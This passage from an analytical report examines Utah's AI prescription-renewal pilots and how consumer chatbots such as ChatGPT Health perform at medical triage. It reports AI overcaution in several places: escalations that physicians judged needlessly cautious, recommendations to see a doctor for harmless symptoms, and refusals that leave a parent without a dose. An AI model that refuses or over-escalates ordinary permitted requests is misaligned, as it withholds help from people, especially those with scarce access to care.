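| Renew | 720 | The first reviewer agreed with 655 and wanted more information about 65. A second reviewer approved about 43 of those 65. |
| Escalate | 280 | Escalation was right for 193 and overly cautious for 87. |

Three figures are cited for how often clinicians and the AI agreed. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure covers the same renewals but counts a case as agreement if either of two physicians approved it. The 99.2% figure, from Doctronic's application to the state, doesn't cover renewals. It is how often the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits.

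Of the three figures, 91% is the best measure of the AI's renewals. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer procedure would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician, who would presumably object to a few. If escalations are included, physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions, though most of the disagreements concerned excessive caution.

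State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be reassuring if two physicians had independently judged the same random sample of cases, but a second review of only the disputed cases could not establish the claim.

Doctronic employed all of the reviewing physicians, and it needs good results to reach the next phase. The reviewers may still have been scrupulous. The state has begun an independent review. On 5 October 2026 it announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its health pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Until those evaluators publish results, the evidence on the AI's judgement comes from the company.

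About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A physician had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of known incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own.

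The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the system described as the "first AI to legally prescribe" had not renewed any prescriptions without a physician's approval. The agreement's initial twelve months ended in October 2026, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to twelve months.

### How much 250 reviews can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 patients' renewals in phase one and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a serious error in as many as 1 in 83 patients. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews approximates this upper limit.

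| Reviews with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% upper bound) | Chance of finding nothing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 (phase two) | 0.3% | 37% |
| 1,250 (both) | 0.24% | 29% |

An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would therefore go undetected in phase one about 78% of the time, and in both phases combined 29% of the time. If the AI later handled 100,000 renewals a year, that error would affect about 100 patients.

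The row for five reviews applies to less common drugs. If a blood thinner accounts for 2% of requests, phase one will include about five patients who take it. Five reviews without an error would not rule out an error rate of 45% for that drug. The state can learn very little about a drug with different dangers from success with hundreds of cholesterol and allergy tablets. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class, as the mistaken version describes, would be a better test than the real one.

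These calculations also assume that the reviewers recognise every serious error. Physicians missed many errors in the trials with wrong AI advice. If Doctronic's physicians recognise only half of the serious errors, the upper bound after phase one doubles to about 2.4%.

Doctronic could change the AI between review phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of escalations too cautious. The state's slides describe this overcaution as good. Patients would get their tablets faster, but the AI might also renew some prescriptions that physicians would have agreed it should escalate. If Doctronic loosens the system between phases, the reviews for the first 250 patients will cover a more cautious version than the one that later operates alone. It would be sensible to restart the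 count of reviewed patients after any change that makes escalation less likely.

In phase three, physicians would review one in every 10 or 20 renewals. They could do better with the same amount of work by reviewing all renewals of the most dangerous drugs and very few of the safest. At the current escalation rate, the AI would also pass 28% of requests to a physician, so physicians would still handle about a third of all requests.

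The state need not demand an error rate of zero, since physicians make mistakes with renewals too. Nobody seems to have good figures on how often they do. If physicians make a serious error in 1 of every 500 renewals, an AI that does so in 1 of every 1,000 would be an improvement. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI or physicians are safer. Utah could randomly assign some requests to the AI and others to ordinary renewal, then compare missed doses, hospital visits and abnormal blood tests.

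### Why agreement is not safety

Suppose a man takes spironolactone for heart failure. A hospital stopped the drug last week because his potassium was dangerously high, but he misunderstood the instructions. He photographs his old bottle and tells the AI that he feels fine. The prescription still looks active in the dispensing records. The AI recommends renewal, and Doctronic's physician reads the interview and agrees. The case counts as a success even though the man takes a drug that could stop his heart.

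The physician in this case may not have been careless. According to Fierce Healthcare, reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". Doctors who read the same incomplete interview will tend to make the same mistake. Their agreement with the AI shows that it reasons much as they would from those facts, but not that the facts are complete. For a routine renewal, completeness is probably more important.

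Disagreement is also a poor measure of danger. If a physician asks for one more blood-pressure reading before renewing an allergy tablet, the request counts against the AI even though the patient was never at risk. Doctronic partly addresses this by rating the risk of each disagreement, but those ratings miss cases where the AI and the physician agreed and were both wrong.

Finding those would require information that neither the AI nor the physician had. Evaluators could obtain the full medical records of a sample of patients after the renewal, ask each patient's regular doctor whether the drug should have been continued, and contact the patients a month later. Tests with patient-actors would also help.

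### The case for access, and the missing records

The state's argument begins with the harm patients suffer when they run out of medicine. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also cites a figure that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A renewal within minutes could be valuable to a person with no doctor and three blood-pressure tablets left, and refusing it also carries a risk.

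The argument describes the problem correctly but does not show how much of it the pilot can solve. Many people stop taking their medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals won't help most of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction in the system", but that figure includes people who cannot afford the drug. In its three-month update, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

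The memorandum deals mainly with whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. The office acknowledges that without the record, the AI lacks information such as recent blood tests, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug, and that these gaps matter most in the care of chronic conditions, which is where the pilot operates. It then compares the AI with existing practice, in which covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

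The office considered three options:

- Require either the medical record or a free video visit with a clinician before any renewal.
- Recommend the record or the visit, and ask patients who decline both to give a reason.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

It recommended rather than required this, reasoning that a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor, the group the pilot was most likely to help. It also argued that a record would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

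That last claim doesn't match the list, which includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine. Good care with each of these drugs involves periodic blood tests, and the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin. It also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill, and that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results before the AI can renew their prescriptions. Doctronic would have to obtain those results, so for these drugs the office has come close to the strict option it rejected.

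The comparison with emergency refills is also weaker than it looks, because a pharmacist's refill only covers the patient until they can reach the prescriber, whereas a patient could use Doctronic several times without going back to the original doctor. Some patients may come to Doctronic because their own doctor refused to renew a drug until they had a blood test. These patients would have a good reason to withhold their records, which are the ones the AI most needs. A compromise would be to allow anyone without a record one 30-day renewal, and require the record or a visit before the next.

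Other proposals in the memorandum are easier to support. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs from the list. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. That objection is reasonable, because a company that asks to make physicians' decisions should expect to be liable for them as a physician would be. The state's later slides list the removal of one drug, clearer terms on liability and better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

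### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, even though renewal seems like "an innocuous task". Without these checks, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

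The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

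The reply is fair for phase one, where the safeguard is strong and suspension would have protected few patients, but it does not answer the board's objection to phases two and three, when that safeguard goes away. The board also compares the AI with a careful physician who reassesses the patient at every renewal, while the memorandum compares it with a tired one who clears a queue. Both kinds of physician exist, and data on ordinary renewals in Utah would help settle how common each is.

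Leaving the board out was a mistake even if the pilot turns out to be safe. Doctronic's application presented the project as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share results with it. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### Federal law and first prescriptions

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore relies partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency could change its position.

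Utah has meanwhile extended the staged design to a harder task, writing first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI issues them. For the next 500 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued, and later checks a weekly sample. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the product is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

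If no serious errors occurred in 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The smaller number may still be defensible, because the pilot covers only creams and other topical treatments, excludes severe acne and restricts the AI to treatments approved in advance. But a renewal starts from another clinician's decision that the patient needs the drug, while Nolla's AI has to make that decision itself from photographs of the face and a set of structured questions.

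Two more pilots, one for renewals and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans, had approval but had not started by early October. Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review of each decision. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others, to test tools and report back. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

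### Should an AI hold a licence?

Licensing law distinguishes practicing medicine from the tools a licensed person uses. An AI that only recommends a renewal to a physician is fairly clearly a tool. In phase three, Doctronic's AI would make most of the decisions itself. That is hard to reconcile with the view of John Whyte of the American Medical Association, who insists that physicians "have to be in the loop".

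Under the current agreement, a physician's name can appear on a renewal as the prescriber, but the state has agreed not to discipline a physician who only lends their name and relies on the AI. The name on the prescription therefore no longer identifies someone who made the decision or would answer to licensing authorities for it. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

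The state's slides describe four long-term models. One would give the AI something like a physician's licence. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three are collaboration with a supervising physician, a framework based on clinical trials, and oversight throughout the product's life. According to a separate set of State of Utah slides, the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for licensing boards, is working on accountability and physician oversight. Those slides also list basic gaps, including the lack of a standard way to report near misses.

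A licence would help by defining what the AI may treat, giving a medical board a formal role from the start, and creating a public record of complaints and restrictions. For example, a board could license an AI to renew blood-pressure tablets but not blood thinners, much as the law limits what different health professions may prescribe.

An AI differs from a licensed doctor in other ways. A company can replace its model overnight, so the model that passed an exam one day may not be the one in use the next. A dangerous fault in an AI can affect every patient who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. The threat of losing a licence makes a doctor careful, but with an AI it can influence only the company. If a board suspended an AI that renewed medicines for half a million people, they would all need another prescriber at once. The company would therefore have to hold the licence alongside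 the AI, seek approval again after major changes, and keep enough physicians available to take over if the board suspended the AI.

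## General chatbots that answer patients directly

When someone describes a symptom to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, no clinician normally reads the answer, so only the person who asked can stop an error. By contrast, physicians would still check a sample of the AI's prescription renewals in the last phase of Utah's pilot.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five concerned a personal symptom or condition. Questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

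### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, where a small group of early users could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists uses such as understanding test results, preparing for appointments and planning a diet. It also states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which matters legally because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do.

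In July, OpenAI began opening the feature to all adult users in the United States, including those with free accounts. By then, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. Early users had most of their health conversations outside the separate space, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation with the user's permission. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking, and encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their provider.

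Utah's prescription system had no access to a recent blood result. Access to records could fix that weakness, but it also makes answers more personal and therefore more directive.

OpenAI's written rules look stricter than its product. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, models were supposed to give medical information without giving regulated advice. But a chatbot that compares a patient's latest kidney test with last year's and explains what the change could mean is tailoring its answer to that patient.

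OpenAI relies largely on training its models to handle emergencies and uncertainty. It reports that more than 260 physicians have given feedback on the models' answers, including on how urgently they should advise someone to see a clinician. It also says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users in July, had become better at recognising urgent cases, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. Those findings come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and results from outside tests are more mixed.

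### The Oxford experiment

In the best-known test of chatbots with members of the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

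When Bean and colleagues gave the full cases directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The LLM groups and the control group each chose the correct action about 43% of the time.

The models recommended the right action only 56.3% of the time, so users who followed them perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place. The "near-perfect" performance this study is known for applies to naming the condition, which matters less than choosing the right action when someone is deciding whether to call an ambulance.

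The conversations show where the right condition got lost.

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full case | 94.9% |
| The model talks with a participant | About 69% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss came mainly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In a case of gallstones, one participant did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Small omissions could change the advice people received. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can signal bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room.

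The second, larger loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

Participants acted out written cases, which may exaggerate the first loss. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts, although they may not know that the location matters. The models are also more than two years old, so the percentages are out of date. The more durable finding is that two tests without human participants failed to predict how people would do with the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on related exam questions when fewer than 20% of participants using them succeeded, and LLMs that played the patients did better than humans.

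### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

If patients leave things out, a chatbot can interview them, as a doctor would. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested this with real symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

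The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate at including the patient's diagnosis in a list of five. It made no clear difference whether the questions came from a medical textbook or from the model. Clinicians who read the same conversations made less accurate lists than the AI did, though they could not ask their own questions.

This is good evidence that interviewing helps with the first loss, but little evidence about the second. Breda and colleagues measured whether the chatbot's list was right, but a patient who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide what to do. The reference diagnoses also came from the patients' own reports, and only 1,228 patients supplied one.

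General chatbots seldom interview people unless set up to do so. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models patients' messages in stages and used an LLM to classify each reply by the action it recommended: give more information, look after yourself, see a clinician, or get urgent care. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment too early. The LLM may have misclassified some replies, and a length limit may have cut some off before they reached a question, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the result.

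### From a question about dizziness to an instruction

Hua and colleagues reproduce ChatGPT-5.5's May 2026 answer to someone who felt dizzy and asked what to do. The answer begins with advice to sit or lie down and not to drive, followed by a long list of signs that call for an ambulance and a list of common causes. Questions about whether the room is spinning and whether the person can walk steadily come only at the end. Each part is sensible, but a dizzy reader may not reach the questions.

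That person asked for instructions and got them immediately, but others get them gradually. Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks what causes dizziness. The chatbot gives an explanation, listing low blood pressure, inner-ear problems, some medicines and, rarely, a stroke. She adds that it started this morning and that the room spins when she turns over in bed. The chatbot replies that her symptoms fit a harmless inner-ear problem that usually passes.

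The output becomes action-directing when the chatbot tells a patient that her symptoms are harmless, because she will then probably stay at home. When she asks what might help, it describes some head movements to try and suggests seeing a doctor if she is no better in a week. That is plainly personal medical advice, but her decision whether to seek care matters more, and she has probably already made it after the previous reply.

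The woman has not mentioned that her right hand has been clumsy since breakfast, because she thinks it is her arthritis. Sudden dizziness with clumsiness on one side can be a stroke. A question about weakness, speech and walking might have helped her, though a disclaimer under the second reply probably would not have.

### Testing ChatGPT Health's sense of urgency

Within days of the January launch, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether other people had played down the symptoms. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department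 now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it under-triaged about 17% of emergencies. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies well but done badly on developing ones, which patients are probably more likely to need help with.

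It also often recommended more care than patients needed. For conditions that patients could safely monitor at home, it recommended seeing a doctor 64.8% of the time, and 95.3% of the time when the vignette gave no test results or examination findings. Some of this caution is easy to defend. One of the home-care cases was a young adult with rectal bleeding from haemorrhoids, and many doctors would want to see that patient at least once.

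A more worrying result concerns suicide. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions of a case in which the patient had thought of a method, but never did so when the researchers added laboratory values and vital signs to the same case. Normal blood results don't show whether someone is suicidal, so this looks like a plain fault rather than a difficult judgement.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today, a news site for British doctors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first objection. The researchers gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form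 of the answer, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Form of the test | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |
| Original wording without the answer format, free answer | 35% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

Every under-triaged free answer recommended seeing a doctor soon, often the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a home test result was high or a symptom returned. The scoring converted these conditional plans to "within 24 to 48 hours", so the under-triage does not necessarily mean that models are more dangerous when they talk normally. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free answers were conditional in this way, and 37% asked the patient a question, which a real patient could have answered.

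The retest does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors, however. When the asthma case included test results that pointed to failing breathing, all six models sent the patient to the emergency department every time they answered the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 versions. The format was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT Health may have been using a weaker model, since the Mount Sinai team's log suggests that it was running on a small version of GPT-5 at the time. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and an independent retest of the current product would be more useful than further argument about the January version.

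Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance so that the chatbot can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. Bean and colleagues' results suggest adding a final step to see what real people do with that advice.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | An experiment with 500 people on fuller warnings | It measured attitudes, not behaviour |
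| Refusal | Indirect: Bean and colleagues' control group | Refusal blocks good answers along with bad ones |
| Advice to seek care | Vignette tests by Ramaswamy, Hua, Fraile Navarro and their colleagues | Errors in both directions, and users may not follow it |
| Asking for missing facts | Breda and colleagues' randomised study | Chatbots rarely do it by default |
| Handing over to a clinician | Supervised systems such as AMIE | Needs a clinician who is available |

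*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard one-line disclaimer with fuller explanations of the risks. The explanations reduced people's trust in LLMs for health information, especially if they were specific to health, but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on an LLM. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who least enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Warnings may therefore be least useful to the people who most need help judging an answer. The experiment had no group without a disclaimer, so it cannot show whether the standard line has any effect.

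Refusal is harder to judge because it prevents a wrong answer from that chatbot, but the patient may then ask a worse one or guess. In the Oxford experiment, people without an LLM did at least as well as those with one, which suggests that refusing did little harm in a country with a good public health website and with the models of 2024. Some places lack such a website, and some patients now use newer models. Refusal can also do direct harm. A parent who asks at two in the morning how much paracetamol to give a feverish child needs a dose based on the child's weight, and can check the answer against the bottle. If the chatbot only recommends calling a doctor, the parent has to guess.

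Advice to seek care works only if the threshold for giving it is right. Thresholds differ widely between models, and patients have no way to know which kind of chatbot they are using. With the short safety instruction in Hua and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet need it. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 14.6% of those cases but failed to recommend it in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

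Asking the user for missing facts has the strongest evidence and takes only a minute or two. It also makes the other safeguards work better, since the answers can reveal a good reason to escalate, such as the clumsy hand. Handing the user over to a clinician would be safer still, but a general chatbot can usually only tell the user to find one. A company can do more if it pays for the staff, as Alan does with its chatbot Mo, whose replies a physician checks within 15 minutes.

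### Laws against posing as a clinician

Several US states prohibit AI from posing as a licensed professional. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing bans on false claims of a medical licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. A chatbot may not use titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving the advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the ban. The law covers the product itself as well as its advertising, so a company could break it if its chatbot introduces itself as "Dr. Lee", even if none of its advertisements are misleading.

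Nevada and Illinois set stricter rules for mental health in 2025. Nevada bars companies from presenting their AI as able to provide mental or behavioural health care. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

Laws like California's address a real danger, because people who believe that a doctor is writing to them have good reason to stop checking. But these laws regulate only how the speaker is identified. A chatbot that calls itself an AI and then tells a woman with a stroke that her dizziness is harmless has not impersonated anyone. California's disclaimer law for AI messages does not cover such a chatbot either, since it applies to clinics and hospitals. The Illinois approach regulates the advice itself, but it also blocks AI support for people who cannot find a therapist.

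### When there is no doctor to ask

The best argument for letting chatbots advise patients directly is that many patients have no better option. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), attributes people's growing reliance on chatbots more to poor access to care than to a preference for the technology. The late-night questions to Copilot are consistent with that explanation. For someone two hours from a clinic, a chatbot should be compared with a search engine, a neighbour or no advice at all, and a chatbot that recognises a stroke every time could save that person's life.

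Supporters of this argument tend to overlook that over-escalation does most harm where care is scarcest. A farm worker may lose a day's wages to a needless appointment and take a slot from someone sicker, whereas a Londoner loses an afternoon. A chatbot that recommends a doctor for nearly every harmless symptom would therefore help people with little access to care much less than its accuracy in emergencies suggests. Bean and colleagues recruited people in Britain and the triage tests used written cases, so neither measured the benefit to people without access to care.

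Chatbots are also used so widely that even a rare error can affect many people. If one in five of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked about a symptom, and one answer in 100,000 wrongly reassured someone in danger, that would be 600 people a week. Refusing to answer any of these 60 million people would almost certainly do more harm. A better policy would be to let chatbots answer freely where the patient can check the advice or a mistake would do little damage, and to require them to ask about danger signs before they reassure anyone.
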